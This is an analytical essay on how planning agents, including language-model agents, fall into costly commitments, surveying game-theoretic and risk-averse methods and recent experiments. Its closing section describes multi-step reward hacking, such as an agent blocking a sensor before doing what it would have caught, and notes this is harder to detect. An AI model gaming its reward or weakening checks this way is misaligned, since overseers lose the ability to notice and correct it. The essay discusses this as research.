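In poker, the agent knows what its opponent wants. A guard who plans patrols may not know which target an intruder values most. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, developed a method for a leader who commits to a strategy and knows only a range for each of the follower's payoffs. It chooses the leader's strategy x to maximize

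min over v in V of u(x, bᵥ(x)).

Here V is the set of all follower payoffs within the ranges, bᵥ(x) is the follower's best response to x if its payoffs are v, and u is the leader's payoff. If the true payoffs lie within the ranges, the leader gets at least this much, assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

The researchers tested the method on a game in which the leader moves two patrols around a small map while an intruder tries to reach one of three exits. The exits are worth 5, 10 and 3 to the intruder, and the leader gets 1 for catching it. The researchers planned the patrols with ranges of different widths, then changed the exit values and recorded the leader's worst result.

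| Width of range | Worst result, values off by up to 1 | Worst result, values off by up to 2 or 3 | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 0.616 | 0.526 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.417 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A leader who trusts its estimates completely expects a payoff of 0.842 but can end up with 0.474 if those estimates are slightly wrong. Using ranges of width 4 instead lowers the expected payoff by up to 0.175 and raises the worst result by 0.193. This is a good trade if errors are fairly likely, but a poor one if the estimates are usually right.

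Underestimating the possible errors can be worse than making no allowance for them. A range of width 2 covers errors of up to 1 in either direction, and the leader gets the guaranteed 0.688 if errors stay within that limit. But if errors can be as large as 2, its worst result is 0.417, which is lower than the worst result of a leader who made no allowance.

An intruder can exploit the leader's caution by hiding its aims, even if they are ordinary. If the leader knows so little that it uses ranges of width 40, it secures only 0.500.

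The method also works against an opponent with limited lookahead whose leaf evaluations are uncertain. Kroer and colleagues tested this on KJ, a poker game with two kings and two jacks. Against a depth-1 opponent with small evaluation errors, widening the uncertainty range from 0.01 to 0.5 reduced the exploiter's winnings only from 1.35 to 1.15 per hand, but a range of 1 reduced them to 0.25. Against a depth-2 opponent, a range of just 0.1 reduced them from 0.67 to 0.05. A player can be much more cautious and still profit against an opponent who makes large mistakes.

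### Exploiting a weak opponent at limited risk

A player who has watched an opponent may have a good model of how it plays, but the model may be wrong or the opponent may change. In a zero-sum game, two quantities measure what is at stake. A strategy's *gain* is how much more it earns against the modelled opponent than perfect play guarantees. Its *exploitability* is how much less than that guarantee it earns against an opponent who responds perfectly to it.

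A *restricted Nash response* balances exploiting a model of the opponent with guarding against errors in that model. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise knows the player's strategy and chooses the most damaging reply. The player then picks the best strategy under that assumption.

| Ann's trust in the model, p | Ann's strategy | Gain | Exploitability |
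|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 40% Rock, 40% Paper, 20% Scissors | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% Rock, 60% Paper | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.8 | Always Paper | 1 | 2 |

Ann could also gain 0.6 by playing Paper 60% of the time and using her safe mixture for the rest. Her exploitability would then be 1.2 instead of 0.4, because she would play Paper 76% of the time overall and Ben could exploit that by playing Scissors.

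The method limits the risk in proportion to the gain. A player who uses perfect play has a gain and an exploitability of at least zero and exactly zero respectively, so the chosen strategy, with gain G and exploitability E, must satisfy pG − (1 − p)E ≥ 0. Therefore

E ≤ Gp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.5, for example, Ann never risks more than she expects to gain.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines this method with limited lookahead. When a program restarts its search in mid-game, it must account for how a different opponent could have punished its earlier moves. The usual shortcuts for this are inaccurate if the program has deliberately departed from perfect play. The paper's program keeps the earlier parts of the game in every search, so the total work grows with the square of the game's length. Errors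 in the leaf values also weaken the guarantee. In Leduc poker with p = 0.5, the program's exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain, although the formula would allow it to equal the gain.

A cautious program can win much less against a weak opponent. When Milec and colleagues fully trusted their model of the opponent, their program beat SlumBot by 1,774 ± 137 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while Modicum had won only 11 ± 9 against the version of SlumBot it faced. But SlumBot's developer had given them the bot's exact strategy, and this version of their program had no protection against a different opponent.

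That program still assumed perfect play after the horizon, so it could miss an opponent's later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives an example from Battleships with a four-square board and one single-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the best plan is to hide the ship there. A program that looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead had a win rate of 0.25, no better than perfect play guarantees, but it won every game when it looked three moves ahead. When the leaf values included the opponent's actual habits, it won every game at any depth.

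Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a program that checks each new strategy before playing it. The program computes exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against the strategy and rejects it if that amount exceeds a fixed budget. A bad model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's profit but can't push its expected loss over the budget. In Leduc poker, the program gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for strong evidence before fully exploiting an opponent. A simpler mixture based on the same evidence exceeded the budget of 0.15 chips per hand by a factor of 13.6.

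An opponent could still fake a weakness, wait for the program to adjust, and then exploit the adjustment. The budget limits the expected loss from this to 0.15 × 800 = 120 chips in a match of 800 hands. Li and Huang's check requires a game small enough to search completely, so it can't be used for full-size poker.

A program can also use its risk budget without regard for later opportunities. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives its program one budget per session for departing from a safe strategy. A version that considered only the current decision captured 63% of valuable later opportunities, while one that estimated the future value of unused budget captured 78%. The budget limits how far the program departs from the safe strategy, so it limits losses only indirectly. Since the budget never refills, an opponent could make small mistakes early on to get the program to use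 it up.

### Average, worst case and worst 20%

So far the danger has come from the opponent's choices. When it comes from chance, a planner needs a rule for weighing unlikely losses. Suppose the charge of 14 in the supplier contract has probability 0.1, and the agent can't leave before the end. The agent finishes with 5 without the charge and −9 with it.

| Rule for valuing the contract | Value | Decision |
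|---|---|---|
| Average of all outcomes | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−9) = 3.6 | Accept |
| Average of the worst 20% | (0.1 × (−9) + 0.1 × 5) / 0.2 = −2 | Refuse |
| Worst case | −9 | Refuse |

The middle rule uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) defines as the expected loss within a chosen worst share of outcomes. For a loss X and a worst share α, *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) gives the formula

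CVaR = min over z of [z + E(max(X − z, 0)) / α].

In the contract, X is 9 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The formula reaches its minimum at z = −5, where it gives a loss of −5 + (0.1 × 14)/0.2 = 2. The worst-case rule uses no probabilities, but an agent following it would refuse the contract even if the charge had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

An agent following either cautious rule turns down a deal worth 3.6 on average. This may be sensible if the agent can't afford to lose 9. But suppose an agent can sign 100 such contracts with independent charges. Together they are worth 360 on average, and even the worst 20% of outcomes average about 300. An agent that applies either rule to each contract separately refuses all of them. If it can survive individual losses, it should apply the rule to the combined result.

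The average and CVaR rules also depend on the estimated probability of the charge. An agent that averages the worst 20% of outcomes refuses the contract if this estimate is above 1/14, or about 7%. An agent that has watched ten of these contracts has a 35% chance of never having seen the charge. If it then used the observed frequency as its estimate, it would set the probability to zero and sign.

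*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated car that can take a detour or a shortcut. The shortcut is better on average but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. A planner that used CVaR with a single estimate of the danger behaved unsafely until it had enough observations of the hazard, while one that considered a set of probabilities compatible with the data stayed safe throughout. However, the more cautious planner may avoid a harmless route until it has more data. A rival who can spread doubt about a route or a contract can therefore keep a cautious agent away from it.

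*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of each step. In one simulation, danger zones had an average reward of zero, so an ordinary planner couldn't tell them from safe ground. Applying CVaR lowered a tail measure of the planner's costs by 97%. The planner still has to search far enough ahead to find the dangerous step.

### Caution that changes as events unfold

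CVaR applied to the total result can make an agent time-inconsistent. Suppose an agent has signed the contract and has a 20% chance of later hearing that the supplier is in financial trouble. If it hears this news, the charge has a probability of 50%. Otherwise the charge never comes, so its overall probability is still 10%. After the bad news, the agent can leave and finish with −4.

At signing, a plan to stay regardless has a worst-20% value of −2 and a plan to leave after bad news has a worst-20% value of −4, so the agent plans to stay. Once the bad news arrives, the worst 20% of the remaining outcomes all include the charge. Staying now has a worst-20% value of −9, so the agent leaves. It finishes with −4, although staying would have averaged −2.

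The supplier can profit from this. It could set the price of leaving so high that the agent would finish with −8.9, and the cautious agent would still pay. If the supplier could also fake bad news, it could get the agent to pay to leave more often.

An agent that chooses the best plan for the total result may therefore have to remember what has already happened and stick to its plan. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that such plans can be inconsistent over time and depend on history. Some popular algorithms try to avoid this by tracking a risk level that changes from step to step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that these methods can miss the best plan however finely they divide the risk levels.

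Another approach applies CVaR separately at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that this makes the agent's choices consistent over time. But the caution compounds across steps. In the example, the worst 20% of outcomes at the first step is the bad news, and the worst 20% after that is the charge, so the agent assigns staying a value of −9 from the outset.

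### Making sure there is a way out

A rule that requires an exit with acceptable losses can protect an agent from a loss it doesn't know about, which a risk measure can't do. Engineers using receding-horizon control often add a *terminal constraint*, which requires each plan to end in a state from which a known backup method can keep the system safe. For example, a self-driving car might consider only plans that end with the car stopped in a safe place. If the model is accurate, the car will always have a safe plan, because it can finish the previous one and then use the backup.

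In the original supplier contract, an agent that has accepted m rounds and then leaves finishes with m − 3m = −2m. Suppose the k = 1 agent accepts a round only if it could leave in the next one with a total loss of at most L. With L = 0, it refuses the contract. With L = 4, it accepts twice and leaves with −4. In both cases it avoids the charge of 14 without needing to know that the charge exists.

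The agent needs to know the next round's exit cost, and the supplier must not be able to raise that cost after the agent accepts. The rule can also exclude good deals. If the contract had no charge and ended for free after five payments, an agent with L = 0 would give up a profit of 5. A larger L gives the supplier a predictable profit. With L = 4, the supplier can collect 4 every time the agent signs.

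Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues proposed a related rule for reinforcement learning in 2019. They define a *dead end* as a state from which every course of action eventually leads to an undesirable ending. If an action leads to a dead end with probability d, the rule lets the agent choose it with probability at most 1 − d. To learn these limits, the agent trains a separate value function without discounting, using a reward of −1 for an undesirable ending and 0 otherwise.

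If any overall loss counts as undesirable, accepting round 0 of the original contract leads straight to a dead end, since the best result after that is −2, so the agent must never accept. In the version with a 10% chance of a charge and no exit, it may accept up to 90% of the time. The rule doesn't account for the size of the loss, so it would treat a charge of 1,400 the same as a charge of 14. The agent also has to learn where the dead ends are, either from its own failures or from records of other agents' failures. A supplier with a new kind of contract could exploit an agent whose records contain nothing similar.

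Alexander Turner and colleagues use a penalty to discourage an agent from changing what it could do later. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals. For each action, it estimates how well the agent could achieve each extra goal afterwards, compares this with doing nothing, and subtracts a multiple of the average difference from the reward:

reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

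Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of extra goal i if the agent takes action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only extra goal is a deal with another supplier, worth 10, which the agent can make only after leaving its current contract. Accepting round 0 reduces that goal's value from 10 to 7, so the penalty is 3λ. The first payment is 1, so the k = 1 agent refuses if λ is above 1/3.

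The agent doesn't have to know about the charge, but its estimates for the extra goal must include the exit cost. If the extra goals are poorly chosen, the penalty may not reflect the danger at all. The formula also penalizes actions that improve the agent's ability to achieve an extra goal. Turner and colleagues intended this as a check on agents that gain too much power, but it can also deter useful investments. A competitor could exploit this caution by making those investments first.

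Keeping options open can be worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its average result. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as building on undeveloped land. The *quasi-option value* of waiting is the extra benefit of being able to use what the decision maker learns before it commits.

Suppose the agent can delay the contract by one round, at the cost of one payment, and will then know whether the charge is coming. The table is for an agent that can't leave the contract once it has signed.

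| Probability of the charge | Sign now | Wait without learning anything | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

At a probability of 0.1, the information is worth exactly the payment the agent gives up by waiting, so signing now and waiting are equally good. At 0.2, waiting is better by 1. This calculation requires an estimate of what the agent will learn and when. A supplier that wants a quick signature can offer a bonus for signing today, which raises the cost of waiting. A rival can keep promising news that never arrives, so the agent gives up one payment after another.

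## What experiments show about language-model agents

A conservative planner follows an explicit rule, so a developer can calculate in advance which losses it will accept. A *language-model agent* is harder to analyse. It is a program that describes a situation to a large language model in text, carries out the action the model chooses, and then describes the result to the model. The model may plan ahead in the text it writes before answering, but it has no setting for lookahead depth, so researchers have to infer from its choices how far ahead it looks.

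### Myopic traps in a graph search

Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other things connected by labelled relations. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent moves from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The agents received a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, and they had information about where each move would lead. In two of the three sets of questions, most answers were one to four moves away.

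Each move has a score for how promising it looks by itself. A first move counted as a myopic trap if it had one of the highest scores but made the answer unreachable, or much further away than another first move would. In the film question, moving to the filming location might score well because the question asks for a place, but it leads away from the director. The researchers identified the traps from the graph, without looking at what any agent did, and made sure that some other first move led to the answer.

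They compared four ways of choosing a move:

- *Single-step choice* takes the move with the best score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores and follows the best one.
- *Lookahead* simulates two moves for each option and compares the totals.
- *FLARE*, the researchers' own method, runs a larger search.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Correct answers |
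|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

The last column averages results across the three question sets, four language models and two agent designs. Beam search chose traps even more often than single-step choice because it ranks routes by the same misleading scores.

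The trap rates and the accuracy figures can't come from the same questions. On the easiest set, beam search chose a trap 69.9% of the time and recovered from 12.9% of its errors. That would limit its accuracy to about 39%, yet it answered at least 77% of the questions correctly with every model. The trap rates probably come from questions selected because they contained a trap, so they don't show how often an agent would choose one in ordinary use.

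The researchers also controlled the first move. All the methods they compared did about equally well when every agent had to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when every agent had to start with a trap. The paper gives no figures for this test, but the test is better evidence than the table that the first move causes the later failure, since nothing else changed. It also suggests that the remaining moves were fairly easy, which may not be true of longer tasks.

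### Why a wider search doesn't help

The paper's proofs explain part of this pattern. An agent that follows step-by-step scores can lose an arbitrarily large amount by making one wrong move. Considering more routes doesn't remove this danger. Suppose a beam search keeps eight routes, and there are nine worthless moves with a score of 1 and one valuable move with a score of 0. The worthless moves fill the beam, and the search drops the valuable one before reaching its reward. A wider beam fails in the same way if there are enough worthless moves to fill it.

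Looking a little further ahead solves this example because the reward comes right after the valuable move. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but the planner in their proof adds the rewards of two moves. That planner corresponds to the k = 2 agent in the supplier contract, and that agent still lost 8.

They also prove that any fixed lookahead depth can fail repeatedly. In a task with H steps, an agent that looks k steps ahead can fall short of the best result by at least

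R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof uses a task in which each important reward is one step beyond the agent's horizon, and the agent guesses wrong whenever two moves look equal. With H = 21, an agent with k = 3 misses five such rewards and an agent with k = 9 misses two.

### How FLARE plans

FLARE works much like UCT, the sampling search used in board games, but it uses a language model to suggest moves and judge the results. For each decision, the model proposes up to eight moves from each position the search explores, and the program simulates 16 routes of up to three moves. The model then compares the routes and scores each as a whole. If a route closely resembles an earlier one, the program reuses the earlier score. FLARE makes the move whose routes have the highest average score, then plans again.

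A small model can gain a lot from FLARE. Wang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE with the much larger GPT-4o using single-step choice. Llama did better in five of six comparisons and scored 58.1% to GPT-4o's 58.2% in the sixth. The search takes a fairly large amount of computation, about 21,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. Without the limit of eight moves, it needed about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy.

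The search still stops after three moves, so the language model's score has to account for anything later. In the supplier contract, FLARE would simulate rounds 0 to 2, in which the agent receives three payments. It would refuse to sign only if the model considered the exit terms when scoring those routes.

FLARE also changes how agents fail. The researchers read 50 failed attempts for each method and set of questions. Single-step choice and beam search failed mostly because of an early mistake that had looked like a good choice. With FLARE, a larger share of failures came from looping or stopping too soon.

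In a further test, the agents attempted 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which some plausible actions make the goal permanently unreachable.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one action at a time | 61.3% |
| Beam search | 66.7% |
| Tree search that commits to a whole plan | 73.5% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, reasoning before it acts | 77.4% |
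| FLARE | 77.8% |

FLARE and the trained policy differ by less than one task in 200. This weakens the paper's claim that agents need explicit search while making decisions, since training may provide much of the same benefit.

The graph experiments also leave out much of what makes commitment traps difficult. There is no opponent, the agent knows where every move leads, and a route to the answer always exists. The detailed comparisons used Llama 3.1 8B, and the strongest model tested was GPT-4o, both from 2024. The proofs assume that an agent picks the move with the best immediate score, but a model that writes out several possible futures and compares them does not do this. Current reasoning models may therefore fall into traps much less often than the tested models did.

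### A supply chain with slow deliveries

Stronger reasoning doesn't always help a group of agents. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the *beer game*, a classic supply-chain exercise. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a manufacturer. Each tries to keep its own costs from unsold stock and unfilled orders low. Orders and deliveries take several periods to arrive.

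The researchers put a language model in each position, using DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 as the weaker models and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 as the stronger ones. Some chains used one model throughout, while others had a single stronger model among three weaker ones from the same family. The researchers ran 32 games of 20 periods for each arrangement.

Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 units per period. The agents knew this, but their orders still fluctuated more at each stage from the retailer up to the manufacturer. This *bullwhip effect* also occurs when people play the game, and it appeared in chains containing only stronger models.

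A common cause is that players forget about goods they have already ordered. Suppose a wholesaler wants 12 units in stock, has 4, and must wait three periods for a delivery. It orders 8. If it looks only at its stock, it orders 8 more in each of the next two periods. If it sells nothing, it ends up with 28 units, 16 more than it wanted.

The language models made a milder version of this mistake. Jiang and colleagues found that in every condition, the agents reduced their next order less for goods on order than for goods in stock, instead of giving both equal weight. The agents could have avoided this mistake without information about the other companies, because they had placed the earlier orders themselves.

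In a supply chain of four companies, each run by a weaker language model that couldn't see the other companies' stock, putting a stronger model in charge of the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that company's cost but raised the chain's total cost. A stronger model at the retailer made orders somewhat steadier. The total cost was lowest when all four models were strong and shared information about their stock and unfilled orders.

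The table gives the median variance in orders, with and without shared information, for chains with the same model in every position and for two earlier experiments with people.

| Players | Without shared information | With shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first experiment | 20.5 | 17.6 |
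| People, second experiment | 30.9 | 19.8 |

For the DeepSeek agents, sharing information reduced the variance slightly more than upgrading all four models did, but for the GPT agents, upgrading reduced it much more than sharing information did.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher total cost to self-interest and myopia together, and argue that stronger reasoning amplifies the agents' overreactions. The self-interest is unsurprising, since each agent's task was to reduce its own cost. The argument about overreaction is less certain, because although the models gave too little weight to goods on order in every condition, this doesn't show that the stronger model's mistakes caused the extra cost.

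A simple ordering rule that set a stock target based on recent sales and subtracted the goods already on their way avoided most of the problem. The researchers found no statistically significant bullwhip effect with this rule. They considered this a drawback because they wanted to imitate human behaviour, but a company would probably prefer it. If an agent tends to neglect known future deliveries, a developer can account for them in a formula instead of relying on the agent to remember them.

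### When retaliation arrives late

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the delayed consequence of a move is the other player's response. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) studies a 60-second version in which two agents choose each second whether to cooperate or defect. When an agent changes its move, the change takes effect after a fixed delay, and the other agent learns of it only then.

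Suppose each choice takes effect after five seconds, the opponent copies whatever it sees, and the payoffs per second are 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator. A player who defects for five seconds gains 2 per second, or 10 in total. The opponent then defects for five seconds while the player cooperates, so the player loses 15, for a net loss of 5. The gain starts five seconds after the player chooses to defect and the loss starts after ten, so an agent that looks eight seconds ahead sees part of the gain and none of the loss. A defection that takes effect in the last five seconds of the game increases the player's total payoff however far ahead the agent looks, because the game ends before the opponent's response takes effect.

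The experiment used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with ten games for each length of delay. The instructions described the delay and directed each agent to maximize its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the other. Each agent had to describe its opponent's character and predict the results of both moves before choosing one.

With both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The decline occurred mainly because one agent exploited the other in more periods, while mutual defection stayed about the same.

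Nishimoto and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A longer delay makes defection more tempting because retaliation comes later, but it also leaves less time for a cycle of retaliation to develop. They reproduced the pattern with a simple program that copies its opponent 80 or 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it defects with a probability that increases by 0.1 or 0.2 per second of delay. At 0.1 per second, this probability reaches 1 after ten seconds, so longer delays can't raise it further and only slow the retaliation.

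The partial recovery is not evidence that the agents became more far-sighted. With a 20-second delay, far-sighted agents would have defected in the last 20 seconds if they knew when the game would end. The researchers measured exploitation in that period and found it less common than with a five-second delay.

One agent's explanation also suggests a mistake rather than a plan. In a game with a five-second delay, it wrote that the other agent's failure to retaliate "indicates patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and then chose to defect. It knew about the delay but apparently mistook a late response for forgiveness. Such an agent may go further against an opponent that retaliates slowly than it would if it expected the retaliation.

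These results come from few games, and all the agents were assigned the same agreeable, anxious and not very conscientious personality. The agreeableness probably matters a lot, since agents often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. Less forgiving agents might not return to it when delays are long. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues had already proved that players can sustain cooperation despite delayed observations if they wait long enough before responding.

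### Knowing the answer and choosing something else

A model may also have the information it needs and fail to use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests for this failure in three kinds of game. In the simplest, a language model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent that picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, so it can estimate how often the opponent plays each action.

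The researchers used *probes*, simple statistical models trained to read a fact, such as the opponent's strategy, from the language model's internal activity just before it chooses. They called the result an internal belief and compared it with the model's answers to direct questions. The internal beliefs were more accurate in four of five tests.

The researchers then calculated what the model would have earned by choosing the best reply to its internal belief. In about 95% of 1,000 games, it would have earned more than it did. That figure includes very small improvements, because a model could do better whenever it gave the worse action even a slight probability. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B captured only 34.4% of the possible gain over random play, and acting on its internal belief would have captured nearly all of the rest.

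Some of the errors came from how the actions were labelled and were unrelated to the opponent. The models often chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but were much less likely to choose it when it was labelled B. Switching the labels showed that the models favoured the letter A rather than whichever action came first in the list.

In a sample game in the paper, A earns the player 4.2 or 4.4, while B earns 9.6 or 7.9. B is better whatever the opponent does, so a wrong prediction of the opponent's move can't explain choosing A.

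Telling the models their own internal beliefs changed their choices considerably and reduced their preference for the letter A, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. In the A-or-B games, altering the models' internal activity to change what they believed about the opponent moved their choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The models' beliefs also became less reliable during long games. The researchers correlated each change in belief with the change that the rules of probability required, and by round 10 of the A-or-B games the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. By then the internal beliefs also changed too little in response to new evidence. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from the model's internal activity. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this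 by making a good first impression and hiding its bad behaviour in the middle. They didn't test this strategy, but it resembles the supplier's early payments.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the A-or-B games, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap between belief and action when there were two actions, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the gap reappeared when there were three. The opponent's strategy was fixed, so choosing well required no planning. The study shows that a model can fail to act on what it knows about an opponent, but it doesn't measure whether a model can foresee that a choice will hurt it later.

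The way an agent receives information can also affect its play. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had agents repeatedly choose routes through a road network with congestion. The agents played closer to the game's equilibrium when they received a summary of past rounds instead of the full transcript, when they were told how much better the best route would have been, and when they were told less about the other agents' choices. A developer might therefore get better decisions by giving the agent the current exit cost as a single figure instead of leaving the agent to find it in a long history.

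### Training a model to make linked decisions

In the supplier contract, the decision to sign affects every later choice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*, trained a small model for a game with a similar link between decisions. Several agents first choose partners and then decide how much effort to invest. In each round, an agent that invests effort x receives

αx − x²/2 + δx × (its partners' total effort) − c × (number of partners).

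Here α measures how productive the agent is alone, δ measures how much partners' efforts reinforce each other, and c is the cost of each partnership. To choose partners well, an agent has to predict how much effort everyone will invest afterward.

One test had eight identical agents, with α = 1, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.2. An agent without partners does best with an effort of 1 and earns 0.50. If all eight partner with one another and each chooses the effort that is best for itself, that effort is 1/(1 − 7 × 0.05) ≈ 1.54, and each earns 1.54²/2 − 7 × 0.2 ≈ −0.22. Even if they agreed on the effort that was best for the group, each would earn only 0.27. An agent that treats gaining partners as progress would therefore do badly in this test.

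The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the effort choices of OpenAI's o3. They then used a reinforcement learning method, ToMPO, to improve its choice of partners. ToMPO rewarded the model for choosing the same partners as o3 and for producing a similar network overall. The reward measured similarity to o3, not the resulting payoff, so the model could learn good choices without learning to predict their consequences.

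The table shows each version's score for the total payoff of all agents. The standard method is GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Each result comes from three simulations of 20 rounds.

| Game | Untrained model | Standard method | ToMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, then effort | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Partners, then two effort decisions | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| Two partner decisions, then effort | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
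| Groups that share a common fund | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

ToMPO did much better than the standard method in two of the games and made little difference in the others. The paper reports an overall improvement of 35%, which matches the increase from 0.99 to 1.34 in the second row. The untrained model scored higher than ToMPO in the first game, the one with eight identical agents.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how close each agent's effort was to the best choice for itself. The ToMPO model scored 0 on this measure in three of the four games. In the common-fund game, a 0 isn't necessarily a failure. If four agents share a fund that multiplies contributions by 1.5, each unit contributed returns only 0.375 to the contributor, so each agent does best by contributing nothing. But if all four contribute fully, each gains a net 0.5 per unit contributed. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored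 a perfect 1 for individual choice in this game and 0 for total payoff.

An earlier test compared several large models in a partnership game with no upper limit on effort. If δ times the number of partners is at least 1, each agent's best strategy is to invest more than its partners, so effort can grow indefinitely. Groups of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agents reached total-payoff scores in the billions, while GPT-4o scored 63 and DeepSeek-V3 18. The two reasoning models were evidently much better at identifying the opportunity for growth. Their advantage was less consistent in the common-fund game, where o3 scored 0.88, DeepSeek-R1 0.75 and DeepSeek-V3 0.76.

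The researchers cite business agreements that a company can't end immediately as motivation for the game. The game tests whether an agent can anticipate the consequences of a partnership, but agents choose their partners again every round and can leave without penalty.

### Failing to foresee a cost and failing to act on it

A language-model agent might sign the supplier contract because it overlooks the later charge, or it might predict the loss correctly and sign anyway. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking the agent to forecast its final total before it decides. Deeper search or clearer information may help if the forecast is wrong. An agent that forecasts the loss correctly and still signs needs a better way to turn its forecast into a decision, such as a rule that refuses any contract with a negative forecast. The experimenter should also run some trials without asking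 for a forecast, because the question might make the agent notice the charge.

By this standard, the single-step agents in the graph search failed at foresight because they never examined the later consequences of their moves. The models in the A-or-B games had the opposite fault, since their internal activity contained better information than their choices reflected. The supply-chain result is harder to classify because, although the agents knew what they had ordered, the experiment doesn't show whether they failed to predict the resulting stock or predicted it and ordered too much anyway.

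| Experiment | Models in the main comparison | Did the model reason in writing before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph search | Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Chose by step-by-step scores or by search |
| Supply chain | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Yes |
| Delayed prisoner's dilemma | GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes, briefly |
| A-or-B games | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss | No |
| Partners and effort | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, with o3 as the expert | Yes |

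The supply-chain study offers the best evidence about reasoning models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and several stronger models have followed it. Newer models may keep better track of goods on order, but they won't necessarily lower the total cost, because a more capable agent that still minimizes its own cost may pass more costs on to others.

None of these experiments includes a counterpart who plans from the start to make a contract expensive to leave. They show that language-model agents can make the kinds of mistakes that a commitment trap exploits, but they do not measure how often a current model would accept such a contract or how much it would lose.

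## Why designers sometimes want a short horizon

A developer can give an agent more foresight by rewarding it for results over many steps. This may help the agent avoid commitment traps, but also lets it learn long plans that raise its reward in ways the developer didn't want. Some researchers therefore propose making agents short-sighted and leaving foresight to an overseer, which may be a person or another model.

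### Reward hacking over several steps

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designer does not want. A chatbot that flatters users to get good ratings does this in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps. An agent might first block a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught.

Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step reward hacking to be much harder to detect than the single-step kind. Early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and the agent can reach situations that no human understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a reliable score, so the result showed that the move was good. If the reward is only a rough measure of what the designer wants, a strange plan with a high score could be either brilliant or a hack.

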